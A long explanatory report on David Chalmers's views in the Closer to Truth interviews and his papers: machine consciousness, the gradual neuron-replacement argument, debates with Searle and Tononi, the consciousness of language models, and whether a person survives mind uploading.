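# David Chalmers on machine consciousness, mind uploading and the singularity in the Closer to Truth interviews

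## The interviews, their dates and the ideas they assume

Closer to Truth is an American public television series about physics, consciousness, religion and the meaning of life. It first aired in 2000 as a roundtable in which a host questioned a small panel. Since 2008 the host has mostly interviewed people one at a time and edited several interviews into a half-hour episode on a single question. The philosopher David Chalmers has appeared in both formats. This report covers what he says in his interviews about three questions: whether a computer could have experiences, whether a person could live on inside one, and what would follow if machines became more intelligent than people.

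Robert Lawrence Kuhn created, writes and presents the series. In an interview with the philosopher John Searle, which Closer to Truth publishes with a transcript, Kuhn says that the relation between mind and brain has occupied him since before his teens, and that he took a doctorate in brain research to study it. He has since written "A Landscape of Consciousness", a survey of more than 200 theories. According to the Deep Transformation interview *Robert Lawrence Kuhn (Part 2)*, he tried to inhabit each theory for a few days while writing it up. Kuhn also has his own term, "virtual immortality", for surviving death as the same first-person self by uploading (moving a mind from a brain to a computer). It is a topic in the Closer to Truth playlist *Transhuman Brains*.

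Chalmers, born in 1966, is an Australian philosopher at New York University. Closer to Truth's biography, *David Chalmers*, traces his reputation to a talk at a 1994 conference on consciousness in Tucson, Arizona, and to his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in pure mathematics, a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science, a 1992 chapter on neural networks and machine understanding, and a course called "Computers and Minds" that he taught in 1996 and 1997. He had been interested in computers and minds for almost two decades when he published his 2010 paper on the singularity, the prospect of machines designing ever more intelligent machines.

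### When Chalmers said what

Kuhn films a guest at length in one sitting and uses the footage for years. In *video (and audio)*, an annotated list of recordings on his website, Chalmers dates one Closer to Truth interview to April 2007, in Irvine, California, and adds that "many other" segments come from the same day. A segment is a short piece of one interview, usually the answer to one question. The producers post segments individually, group them into playlists with other guests' answers, and edit parts of them into episodes. Closer to Truth's topic guide *Mystery of Consciousness* lists the episodes, the playlists and an early roundtable together without dates.

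The date on a video or podcast is its release date, and the views in it may be much older. The gap is probably largest for Closer to Truth's *Can Brain Alone Explain Consciousness?* (2026), the podcast edition of a season 16 episode that follows Searle and Chalmers over fifteen years. The podcast came out on March 25, 2026. Chalmers dates another of his interviews for the series to April 2014, and fifteen years before that is 1999, close to the first roundtables. If the episode does combine footage from 1999 and 2014, a listener who took the podcast's date for the date of the views would be wrong by about twelve years for some remarks and by more than twenty-five for others.

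The table lists Chalmers's appearances that are relevant to mind and machines. "Before" and "after" refer to the 2010 paper and, where the evidence allows, to the filming.

| Appearance | What dates it | 2010 paper | Transcript found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtables with Searle: "What is Consciousness?", "Strange Physics of the Mind?", "Do Brains Make Minds?" | Broadcast 2000 | Before | No |
| Irvine session | Filmed April 2007 | Before | No |
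| "Why is Consciousness So Mysterious?" (season 1, episode 3) | Season launched 2008 | Before | No |
| "Can Brain Explain Mind?" (2, 4); "Is Consciousness Fundamental?" (3, 8); "Is the Person All Material?" (4, 4); "Why Explore Consciousness and Cosmos?" (6, 12) | Probably Irvine footage | Probably before | No |
| Tucson session | Filmed April 2014 | After | No |
| "Toward a Science of Consciousness?" (14, 9) | Probably Tucson footage | Probably after | No |
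| "Can Brain Alone Explain Consciousness?" (16, 7) | Spans fifteen years | Probably both | No |
| "Does Consciousness Require a Radical Explanation?" (18, 4) | Filming undated | Broadcast after | No |
| New York session | Filmed April 2019 | After | No |
| "What Would Transhuman Brains Mean?" (21, 13) | Filming undated | Broadcast after | No |
| Segment on the physics of consciousness | Undated; remarks in it point to 2014 or later | Probably after | Yes |
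| Conversation on his book *Reality+* | About 2022 | After | No |

Some of these dates are inferences. The early seasons are assigned to Irvine because Chalmers lists nothing from the series between 2007 and 2014, but his list is incomplete, since it also omits the 2000 roundtables. In the physics segment, Kuhn mentions the "couple of decades or more" since Chalmers began this work, which gives 2014 at the earliest if counted from the 1994 talk. Closer to Truth's *David Chalmers on Virtual Worlds and the Problems of Philosophy* introduces *Reality+*, published in 2022, as a new book. A Closer to Truth podcast with the same title, released on June 3, 2026, is very likely the same recording.

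The season and episode numbers are solid for six of the episodes above, those from seasons 1, 3, 6, 14, 16 and 18, because Closer to Truth's *The Mystery of Consciousness* gives the same numbers. Closer to Truth's *Why is Consciousness So Mysterious?* and *Can Brain Explain Mind?* directly confirm Chalmers's presence, as does the description of the season 16 episode. The evidence is equally secure for two of the roundtables, since Closer to Truth's *Strange Physics of The Mind?* and CUNY TV's *What is Consciousness?* both place Chalmers and Searle on panels with the physicists James Trefil and Fred Alan Wolf. The evidence is weaker for "What Would Transhuman Brains Mean?", the title closest to uploading. General episode listings credit Chalmers, but the series' own playlist on the subject names no guests.

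The other difficulty is that the programs are short. "Why is Consciousness So Mysterious?" lasts 26 minutes and 46 seconds and has seven guests, which leaves under four minutes for each, including Kuhn's questions. Segments allow more time. The eleven videos in one playlist, "Is Consciousness Fundamental?", average about nine and a half minutes. (The *Reality+* podcast, at almost 75 minutes, is an outlier.) The 2010 paper, for comparison, fills 59 journal pages. On screen, Chalmers more often states a conclusion than gives a full argument. In the physics segment, for instance, he says that explaining consciousness by quantum processes works no better than explaining it by classical ones, but his argument for this is in his books and papers.

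### The hard problem

In this debate, consciousness means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The hard problem is Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processing in a brain is accompanied by experience at all. "Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness" (1995) contrasts it with "easy" problems, such as how a brain tells stimuli apart, directs attention or reports on its own states. The easy problems may take a century to solve, but it is clear that solving them means finding the mechanisms that perform these functions. When someone burns a finger, a physiologist can trace the signal up the arm and explain the jerk of the hand, the cry and the later caution around stoves, but this leaves open why the burn hurts.

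In the Closer to Truth segment on physics, Kuhn, not Chalmers, uses the phrase "hard problem". Chalmers never defines it there, but he relies on the idea when he discusses the old materialist claim that pain simply is the firing of certain nerve fibres. He grants that the view is attractive and then objects that "the question is can you explain consciousness in terms of those physical processes?" On his account, nobody is entitled to say that experience *is* a brain process until they have explained experience in terms of that process.

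He holds newer theories to the same standard. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff identify consciousness with the collapse of the wave function, in which a quantum system spread over several possible states settles into one. Chalmers objects that this changes the physical process but doesn't explain consciousness, because one can still ask why a collapse feels like anything, just as one could with the nerve fibres.

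In his interview with Kuhn, Searle argues that the mystery of consciousness is temporary and would disappear if people fully understood how and where the brain produces it. Many materialists would add that an identity needs no further explanation. Water is H2O, for example, and nobody asks why H2O should be accompanied by water. The two sides disagree about whether the explanatory gap comes from ignorance about brains or from the nature of physical explanation. Chalmers believes the latter. He argued in 1995 that physical explanations account for structure and function, so even a complete set of them would not explain experience. More neuroscience alone won't settle the dispute, since each side already has an account of what the new findings would mean.

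### Functionalism, the biological view and property dualism

Functionalism about consciousness and the biological view are rival accounts of what a system needs in order to be conscious. Property dualism is about a separate question, whether experience is itself a physical property. Chalmers is a dualist who thinks computers could be conscious, which looks contradictory when people confuse the two questions, as they often do.

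Functionalists about consciousness hold that it depends on how a system is causally organised, not on what it is made of. If pain goes with a certain inner pattern, which bodily damage sets off and which causes distress, wincing and avoidance, then a silicon system with the same pattern would be in pain too. Searle tells Kuhn that behaviourists equated mind with outward behaviour, which nobody who feels a pinch can believe about himself, and that functionalists repaired the theory by adding the mechanism between stimulus and response. When computers arrived, he says, many functionalists took that mechanism to be a program, which can run on any suitable hardware.

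Searle calls this computer version preposterous because of his Chinese Room argument. He imagines answering questions in Chinese by looking up the replies in a set of rules. His answers are correct, but he still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running the right program is not enough for a mind. The example is about understanding, and applying it to experience takes a further step that Searle does not spell out for Kuhn. He and Chalmers had been arguing for some time before they shared a panel. The *New York Review of Books* printed a reply by Chalmers to Searle in May 1997.

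On the biological view, consciousness depends on the biological make-up of brains, so no nonbiological system can have it. Proponents usually compare consciousness to digestion. A computer model of a stomach does not digest food, however accurate it is, and by the same reasoning a model of a brain would not feel anything. Searle is the guest nearest to this view in the Chalmers episodes, although his published position is slightly weaker. He allowed that an artefact could be conscious if it duplicated the causal powers of a brain, but denied that running a program duplicates those powers.

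Property dualists hold that experience is a property of the world that can't be reduced to physical properties but is tied to them by laws. The view doesn't involve a soul. Searle explains to Kuhn that the older "substance" dualists believed in two kinds of thing, minds and bodies, whereas property dualists believe in one reality with two kinds of feature. For example, a property dualist would say that a complete physical description of a coffee drinker's brain leaves out the taste of the coffee, even though the taste is a real feature of the drinker and occurs by law whenever the brain is in that state.

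In the physics segment, Chalmers works through an example that he calls dualist. He starts from integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's proposal that a system is conscious when it integrates enough information. Chalmers reads this as a basic law leading from physics to consciousness. He then adds a law in the other direction, that consciousness collapses the wave function. Kuhn objects that if a mechanism creates consciousness, consciousness can hardly be fundamental. Chalmers replies that neither law explains consciousness away. Physicists treat space, time and mass as fundamental and still write down laws for how they behave, and he wants to do the same for experience. He adds that the proposal won't combine with panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present in all matter, because consciousness would then be collapsing wave functions constantly.

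This also bears on Searle's main objection to property dualists. If physical events have only physical causes, an extra nonphysical property can do nothing, so nobody ever drank because he was thirsty, which Searle finds incredible. The collapse proposal would avoid that conclusion by giving experience an effect on the physical world. It relies on speculative physics, as Chalmers readily admits, and he says this physics is not especially popular among physicists. He later developed the proposal in a 2022 paper with Kelvin McQueen.

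Property dualism leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. The laws that a property dualist believes in might link experience to living tissue or to a pattern of organisation that a computer could share. Chalmers holds that they link it to organisation, and his best-known support for this is a thought experiment in which chips replace a brain's neurons one at a time.

### The 2010 paper

"The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010 (volume 17, pages 7 to 65). Chalmers asks what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people, and how people should prepare. He begins with the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines with human-level intelligence (which he calls AI) lead to machines above that level (AI+) and then far above it (AI++), and considers what might prevent this. He then discusses how to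 design such machines, including what values to give them and whether to confine them to a simulated world at first. The last part is about the place of humans once such machines exist. One option is uploading, so Chalmers asks whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. In 2012 the journal published two special issues on the paper, with 26 commentaries, as well as his reply to them.

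Around that time, Chalmers gave several interviews that he identifies as being about the singularity, but they were for other programmes: a short one in Tucson in April 2010, one for the podcast *Philosophy Bites* that May, and one for *Singularity 1 on 1* in March 2012. He describes his Closer to Truth interviews as being about consciousness and mathematics. The series is therefore a better guide to the theory of consciousness behind the paper than to its argument about an intelligence explosion.

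## Why Chalmers thinks a computer could be conscious

Chalmers thinks that a silicon system could have experiences, even though he also thinks that no account of physical processing explains why experience exists. These views look hard to combine, because someone who can't explain how a brain produces consciousness seems to have no grounds for claiming that a chip could.

Chalmers thinks physical processes alone don't account for consciousness, whether in a brain or a computer. In his view, basic laws of nature also link experience to physical systems, based on the pattern of cause and effect among their parts, whatever the parts are made of. His principle of organisational invariance says that any two systems with the same fine-grained causal organisation have the same kind of experience. "Fine-grained" means that the systems match in their internal workings as well as their outward behaviour,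 which for a brain means roughly down to individual neurons. He has held this view since the 1990s, and Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, still calls silicon "just as apt as carbon" as a basis for consciousness.

The principle concerns the laws of the actual world. Chalmers is also known for the philosophical zombie, a hypothetical creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. He thinks zombies are conceivable and could exist in a world with different laws. He doesn't think anyone could make one in the actual world by copying a brain in silicon, because the laws that give the brain its experience would give the copy the same experience.

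In his printed remarks from Closer to Truth, Chalmers describes the puzzle of consciousness but says almost nothing about computers. *Virtual Immortality* (Kuhn 2016) quotes him from the series asking why "vast neural circuits and computational mechanisms" come with experience at all. He adds that a complete map of his brain, down to the particles, would not tell him how mothballs smell if he had never smelled them. On this view, neither neurons nor computations explain experience. In the 2010 paper, he uses this point to defend the possibility of conscious machines, arguing that our ignorance of how silicon could be conscious is no special problem for silicon, since we don't know how neurons could be conscious either.

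That only answers an objection. Chalmers's positive case for conscious machines relies on a thought experiment from his 1995 paper "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia", which also appears in *The Conscious Mind*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) The 2010 paper reuses the thought experiment in its discussion of uploading.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

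A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Suppose a surgeon replaces one with a silicon chip that does the same job. Sensors on the chip detect signals from neighbouring cells, and the chip computes what the neuron would have done and sends out the same signals at the same moment. The neighbouring cells and the patient carry on as before. The surgeon then replaces a second neuron, then a third. Where two chips are side by side, they can exchange signals directly, without the chemistry in between. Eventually the skull contains only chips, connected in the pattern of the original neurons, and the patient talks, winces and complains exactly as before.

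Suppose this final system has no experience. The patient had experience at the start, so he or she must have lost it along the way, either at a single step or gradually.

If consciousness vanished at a single step, one more chip would make the difference between a full inner life and none, even though that chip was otherwise like the rest. The surgeon could also replace the cell a little at a time, until a few molecules made the difference between a vivid visual field and nothing. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe in a law of nature with a jump like that. Water does freeze abruptly, but its molecules rearrange when it does, whereas the brain's organisation stays the same throughout the surgeon's replacements.

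Gradual fading is harder to dismiss. Chalmers imagines a patient called Joe, halfway through the process, who looks at a bright red shirt but experiences only a washed-out pink. Because his organisation is unchanged, Joe still says and judges that the red is vivid. He is not lying, ill or confused, and he reasons well about everything else. Yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, and paying closer attention would not correct him. Chalmers grants that Joe is conceivable but argues that he is not a realistic possibility. People who really are this wrong about their own experience, such as patients who deny that they are blind, have something wrong with how their minds work, and Joe does not. If experience neither vanishes suddenly nor fades gradually, the patient remains conscious.

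The argument works equally well for a row of separate systems, each with one more chip than the last, so it doesn't depend on a single patient surviving the whole series.

The fading qualia argument, if it works, shows only that the silicon brain experiences something. It might still experience blue where the neural brain experienced red. Chalmers has a second argument against this, which he calls dancing qualia. If the two ends of the series differ in this way, two systems somewhere along it must have noticeably different experiences even though they differ in only a small share of their parts. Suppose one head contained both versions of that part, the neural circuit and a silicon backup, with a switch between them. Flicking the switch would turn the patient's red into blue and back, and the patient would notice nothing. Chalmers considers this even less believable than the case of Joe.

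The argument depends mostly on the premise that a rational and attentive person whose mind works normally cannot be hugely wrong about their own current experience. All the evidence for this premise comes from biological brains. A defender of the biological view can say that a half-silicon patient is exactly the kind of person whose judgements about their experience we should expect to be wrong. It is also slightly awkward for Chalmers to insist that judgement matches experience, since his own zombies make all the same judgements about their experience that people do, and those judgements are false. He therefore needs the laws of this world to keep judgement and experience matched. He argues that it would be very strange if they didn't, which is a decent reason to favour his conclusion but well short of a proof.

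The argument also assumes that a chip can do a neuron's job. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of the biological view, one of which denies that familiar kinds of computers can match the relevant functions. He finds neither version entirely compelling. Closer To Truth's *Virtual Immortality*, Kuhn's current web page on the subject, describes some of what a chip might have to match. Each neuron contains about 50 billion proteins, some of which form memories, and the brain also has 40 to 130 billion glial cells, which scientists once thought merely supported the neurons. Chalmers can answer that the chip could reproduce more of what a neuron does. But a device that reproduced every chemical effect of a cell would be less like a computer chip, so the conclusion would have less to do with computers.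 The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Kuhn that copying the motion of every molecule is probably unnecessary, and that the synapses and the wiring are more likely to be the right level to copy.

### Searle's case against programs

Searle is more open to conscious machines than his reputation suggests. When Kuhn asked whether a nonbiological system could be conscious, Searle compared the question to whether a machine can pump blood as the heart does. Artificial hearts exist, and, as he said, "you don't need feathers in order to fly".

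John Searle rejects the idea that minds are programs. In his Closer To Truth interview, he argues that if they were, he could acquire any mental capacity he lacks just by running the program for it, and he offers the Chinese Room as a counterexample. He also told Kuhn that people confuse simulation with duplication. A perfect computer simulation of a brain would no more be conscious, he said, than a perfect simulation of a rainstorm would make anyone wet.

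Chalmers replies in *The Conscious Mind* that a simulation has some properties of the thing it simulates but not others. A simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness depends on water. But a simulation does have the properties that depend only on organisation, so a simulated pocket calculator really adds. If consciousness also depends only on organisation, then a good enough simulation of a brain is conscious. The rainstorm comparison presupposes that consciousness is like wetness, and the replacement argument is directed against that assumption.

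His answer to the Chinese Room is a variation on the surgeon's series. He starts with the brain of a Chinese speaker and replaces each neuron with a tiny demon that does the neuron's job. One demon then takes over its neighbours' work, and this continues until a single demon runs between billions of slips of paper that record what each neuron would be doing. This demon is in roughly the same position as Searle in his room. If no step removed any experience, the whole system still has the Chinese speaker's experience, even though the demon understands no Chinese. Many people will reject the argument because it implies that a system of one demon and many slips of paper is conscious. The reply also applies only to a rule book that tracks a brain neuron by neuron. Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think that a long list of stock answers would be conscious, because such a list lacks the brain's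 organisation.

Searle published his own version of the silicon brain in a 1992 book, before Chalmers published his. The patient finds that "the area of your conscious experience is shrinking", while outward behaviour stays the same. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. In the book, this is one of several outcomes Searle considers possible, though Kuhn's web page presents it as what Searle thinks would happen.

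Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's head corresponds to the panic. Wanting to cry out is a new thought, but the chips are doing exactly what the neurons would have done. The patient would have to be thinking with something other than his brain, which is an odd result for Searle, who rejects dualism. Without the panic, the patient's case is the same as Joe's.

### Integrated information theory and the physics segment

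Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory causes a different problem. Chalmers uses it as his law connecting physics to consciousness in the Closer To Truth segment, but Tononi denies that a computer simulation of a brain would be conscious. He told Kuhn that it would be a perfect "zombie", which other people would mistake for the original. In a 2015 paper that Kuhn's page quotes, Tononi and Koch compare it to a simulated star, whose gravity does not bend space around the computer.

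They say this because their theory is about physical causes. A system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts together constrain one another's past and future states in a way that the parts separately do not. In a brain, billions of neurons act on one another directly. An ordinary computer simulating a brain uses the same circuits it would use to run any other program. Its processors update numbers in memory, and one simulated neuron acts on another only in the sense that one number is used to calculate the next.

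This is not the biological view. Koch told Kuhn that the relationships between the brain's parts are critical and the stuff they consist of is not. Chips that physically acted on one another as neurons do could therefore qualify, so the theory can agree with Chalmers about the surgeon's last patient while disagreeing with him about software. (Koch's remarks to Kuhn don't all point the same way. He also said that a "software construct" with the brain's wiring, at the right level, would be conscious, which is hard to square with the 2015 paper.)

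Chalmers can't accept Tononi's theory exactly as stated and also think that a brain simulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious. In the segment, he doesn't commit to that exact version. He offers the theory as an example of what he wants, which is a mathematical law specifying which physical states are accompanied by consciousness. A law based on the organisation of the running program would suit him equally well. The tension between his views is therefore mild, although a viewer who knew only this segment could easily misjudge his view of computers.

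His suggestion that consciousness collapses the wave function may be more of a problem. The surgeon's argument assumes that every patient in the series behaves alike, with or without experience. But if experience affects what happens in the brain, a patient who lost it might behave differently. To prevent that, the chips would have to reproduce the effects of experience as well as the neurons' ordinary signals. Chalmers doesn't discuss this in the segment.

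### Kuhn's ranking of theories

Kuhn asks what each theory of consciousness would imply for machines if it were true. In a 2016 essay, he does this for nine theories, first for conscious AI and then for uploading. He regards conscious AI as necessary but not sufficient for uploading a person. Kuhn (2024) later sorted a much larger set of theories into groups in *A landscape of consciousness*, and he ranks many of those groups for uploading on his current web page.

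| If this theory is true | Could AI be conscious? (2016) | Could a person survive uploading? (2016) | Uploading (current page) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism or materialism | Almost certainly | Surely | Yes |
| Epiphenomenalism (experience is real but has no effects) | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Highly likely | Highly likely | Likely |
| Quantum consciousness | Likely, but harder | Somewhat likely | Probably |
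| "Qualia force" (a new basic force or law) | Open | Possibly | Not ranked |
| "Qualia space" (integrated information theory) | Open | Possibly | Possible, but open |
| Panpsychism | Likely | Probably | Probably |
| Dualism | Seemingly impossible | No | No (mostly) |
| Consciousness as ultimate reality | Anything could be | Doesn't matter | Likely |

Chalmers is a dualist, but not of the kind to which Kuhn's table gives its firmest "no". Kuhn defines dualism there as belief in a separate nonphysical substance that the physical world does not causally determine, and he answers "no" because copying a brain would leave that substance out. Chalmers believes in nonphysical properties that natural laws tie to physical organisation, so copying the organisation would bring them along. He fits better under "qualia force", which Kuhn leaves open, or near non-reductive physicalism, which Kuhn describes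 as closely related to property dualism and ranks as highly likely. Kuhn also says that functionalism does not apply to dualism. That is true of the kind he defines, but Chalmers combines functionalism with dualism.

The word "mostly" on the current page partly fixes this. Kuhn now makes an exception for theories in which psychophysical laws produce the nonphysical component automatically, and then asks whether those laws would work as well for a virtual mind as for a brain. Chalmers uses his fading qualia argument to argue that they would. Kuhn writes that virtual immortality is impossible unless experience would survive the silicon replacement unchanged.

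### From silicon brains to language models

The surgeon's series begins with someone who is already conscious and keeps the organisation fixed throughout. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, is not a copy of anyone's brain. The argument answers the objection that such a model can't be conscious because it runs on silicon, but it gives no other reason to think the model is or isn't conscious. In 2026, after a start-up announced a simulated fruit-fly brain, the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggested that if the right computations are enough for consciousness, emulating whole brains is more likely to produce it than building language models, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter.

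To judge whether language models are conscious, Chalmers has to weigh theories against one another, as he did in a November 2022 talk that he published in August 2023. He listed six things that consciousness might require and that the models of the time arguably lacked: biology, senses and a body, models of the world and of oneself, recurrent processing (feedback loops), a global workspace that shares information across the system, and unified agency. On mainstream assumptions, he said, each has at least a one-in-three chance of being required. If the six were independent, the chance that none is required would be at most (2/3)⁶, or about 9 percent. They aren't independent, which raises the figure, and there may be requirements nobody has thought of, which lowers it. He put the chance that the models of the time were conscious at "somewhere under 10 percent."

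He gave at least a 50 percent chance that sophisticated systems with all of these features except biology would exist within a decade, and at least a 50 percent chance that such systems would be conscious. Multiplying the two gives a chance of at least 25 percent. He warned against taking any of these figures too seriously, and his own estimates are somewhat higher because he thinks consciousness is more widespread than mainstream theories allow. For example, he rejects biology as a requirement, and removing it raises the result of the first calculation from 9 percent to about 13 percent. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that he cites, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 percent were against it. Only about 3 percent thought that existing systems were conscious.

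By 2026 several items on the list had changed. In *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?* (2026), an interview with the journalist Chris Hayes on Why Is This Happening?, Chalmers points out that models now routinely process images and sound, and that AI agents act on the internet and plan ahead. In five-minute Turing tests, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, one model passed for the human 74 percent of the time. Chalmers says that as a student he would have assumed such a machine was conscious. He and others now hesitate because the models learn by imitating human text, which gives another explanation for why they sound like people. When Hayes suggests that this makes consciousness unnecessary to the explanation, Chalmers answers that human behaviour also seems explainable without it.

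Chalmers gives Hayes no new percentage. He says the consensus in the field is that current systems are "most likely not" conscious, and he asks those who are certain of this to name the "X-factor" that the machines lack. He returns to the silicon neurons more cautiously than in 1995, saying it is "very unclear" why they should be any worse at producing consciousness. On whether future systems that match or exceed the best humans would be conscious, he is "tentatively inclined to yes". According to the blurb for MS NOW's *The AI End Game* (2026), the podcast release of June 2, he argues that nothing prevents machines from becoming truly conscious, which is firmer than anything he tells Hayes.

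The newsletter also describes two of his papers from around the same time. In one, Chalmers reviews the tests that scientists use to detect consciousness and concludes that none can settle whether an AI system has it, and that the evidence on both sides is weak. In the other, he asks what it would take to find a computational correlate of consciousness, the machine counterpart of the brain processes that accompany experience in people. Organisational invariance doesn't supply one, because it implies that a perfect copy of a conscious system is conscious but leaves open how much of the organisation a different kind of system would need.

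Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, takes up that question in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). He grants that experience depends on organisation and distinguishes five levels at which the relevant organisation might lie, from outward behaviour up to the relation between an organism and its environment. In his illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 1 percent to roughly 80 percent, depending on how one reads the evidence and which theories one trusts.

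## Whether a person could survive being uploaded

Even if Chalmers is right that a good enough computer model of a brain would be conscious, the person who wakes up in the computer might not be the one who was scanned. It might be someone new who has the scanned person's memories and wrongly believes he has lived that person's life. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) includes whether the original person would survive among the "life-or-death questions" that people may face in the coming decades or centuries. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) reprints that paper's arguments on the question as a separate chapter.

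Chalmers's functionalism doesn't settle whether a person would survive uploading, as he shows by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and therefore the same kind of experience, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. Sharing a person's organisation therefore doesn't guarantee being that person. Someone could accept every step of the neuron-replacement argument and still think that uploading would kill them.

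### Three ways to upload a brain

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and record, layer by layer, where its neurons are and how they connect. They then load the data into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. The process destroys the original brain. Chalmers says many people expect this form of uploading to become feasible first.

In gradual uploading, tiny robots take the place of the surgeon in the neuron-replacement thought experiment. Each robot learns to imitate a neuron and then replaces it. The new parts may sit inside the skull or run on a computer elsewhere that communicates with the remaining brain by radio. This method also destroys the brain, but only a little at a time.

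Nondestructive uploading leaves the brain intact and working. It would need something like today's brain scanners, but sharp enough to record individual synapses in action. Chalmers wrote that no such technology was on the horizon. His argument requires only that it be possible, because the case where the original survives is what makes people doubt the other two kinds of uploading.

### The argument that the upload is someone else

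Chalmers imagines that a machine scanned and uploaded Dave yesterday without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's friends and possessions. DigiDave remembers the same friends, but most people would say that he has no claim to Dave's house, because BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy.

Now suppose the scan had destroyed the brain. The computer would have received the same data, and DigiDave would have woken up in the same state. If he isn't Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying a brain in another room could turn him into Dave, so destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a copy.

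One possible answer is the closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Dave survives as BioDave if BioDave exists, and as DigiDave if he doesn't. The drawback is that Dave's survival depends on facts about somebody else. Whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on whether the technician remembered to destroy the brain.

An optimist could instead insist that DigiDave is Dave in both cases. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to being Dave, and if both are Dave, they are the same person. That is hard to believe once one has a headache and the other doesn't.

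Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed a person whose two brain hemispheres end up in separate bodies and both work well. Parfit held that neither resulting person is identical to the original, but that both have the relation to him that makes ordinary survival worth having. On this view Dave survives twice, and Chalmers notes the awkward consequence that DigiDave may have as much right to the house as BioDave.

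### The argument from gradual replacement

In another of Chalmers's thought experiments, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, none of his biological brain remains. Chalmers assumes that Dave's experience stays the same throughout, and asks whether the resulting person is still Dave.

Dave is surely still the same person after the first month. If he is the same person from each month to the next, then he is the same person at the end, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who disagrees has to name a month in which Dave died. Chalmers can then divide that month's work into smaller steps until a single neuron makes the difference between life and death, but people lose neurons every day and no one supposes that this kills them.

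A critic might say that survival comes in degrees, so a little less of Dave survives each month. Chalmers answers that the everyday replacement of matter in our brains would then be slowly killing us too. His answer is weaker than it looks, because new atoms in a living cell keep an organism going, whereas every chip leaves less of the organism. Someone who thinks that we are organisms therefore has a principled reason to treat the two cases differently.

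Chalmers then speeds the process up, from years to hours and then to minutes. He adds that Dave can stay awake. Replacing one neuron doesn't interrupt Dave's experience, so his experience is continuous from moment to moment and hence through the whole procedure. There is a single stream of consciousness from start to finish, and where there is a single stream, Chalmers argues, there is a single person. (He needs continuity only to be enough for survival, not to be required for it, so dreamless sleep is no objection.)

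The last step is to replace the whole brain at once. If Dave survives a replacement that takes seconds, Chalmers finds it hard to see why he would not survive an instant one. But Chalmers concedes that continuity becomes less secure as the pieces get larger, and in the instant case no half-replaced Dave connects the original man to the final system. He thinks this step is where the pessimist can best resist the argument. A ship whose planks the crew replace one by one plausibly remains the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch does not. Chalmers is wary of the comparison because whether the ship is the same may be merely a question about words, and whether Dave survives seems to be more than that.

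### Which claims conflict, and what Chalmers concludes

The two arguments together rest on four claims:

- If Dave's brain survives the upload, DigiDave is not Dave.
- If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the brain is destroyed.
- Dave survives gradual uploading.
- If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.

Each of the four claims is plausible, but any three of them rule out the fourth if surviving means being the same person. Parfit denies that it means this. His reply is attractive because it lets an optimist agree that DigiDave is not identical to Dave and still say that Dave survives.

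The fourth claim can also support either conclusion. If gradual and instant uploading don't really differ, someone who is sure that instant uploading is death should conclude that gradual uploading is death too. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, in the title of a 2016 paper, call it a fallacy to favour gradual replacement over scanning and copying. Chalmers does favour gradual replacement. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival and would be happy to undergo it if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological life. His instincts about destructive uploading are optimistic, but he says he would hesitate.

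This is partly because Chalmers has no settled theory of personal identity. He leans towards psychological theories, on which a person continues as long as memories and other mental states carry on in the right way, and away from biological ones, which require the same living brain or body. Philosophers in general are split. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers were asked about a teleporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, a case that raises nearly the same problem as destructive uploading. Of those surveyed, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death. Supporters of a psychological view favoured survival by 67 to 22 percent, while supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70 to 12 percent.

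Chalmers also predicts that gradual uploading would convince most people once their friends had done it and said they felt the same. He is probably right, but the friends' reports would be poor evidence of survival. By hypothesis, the new circuits produce the same speech as the old neurons, so the friends would say they felt the same whether or not they had survived.

### Rebuilding a person from records

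Chalmers thinks he may die before anyone can upload him gradually. One alternative is to preserve the brain at low temperature and hope that a later civilisation can revive or scan it. He thinks revival would be like waking from a long coma. Scanning without revival raises the same doubts as destructive uploading, and he points out that people who sign up for preservation already have to decide whether to ask for revival or scanning.

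Chalmers also suggests that a superintelligent machine might reconstruct people who leave no brain behind, using brain scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and other people's memories. Human brains have much in common, which limits what the parts missing from these records could have been like. If the machine built a working duplicate of Einstein's mind this way, an optimist would say that Einstein had woken up, and a pessimist would say that someone had made a good copy of him.

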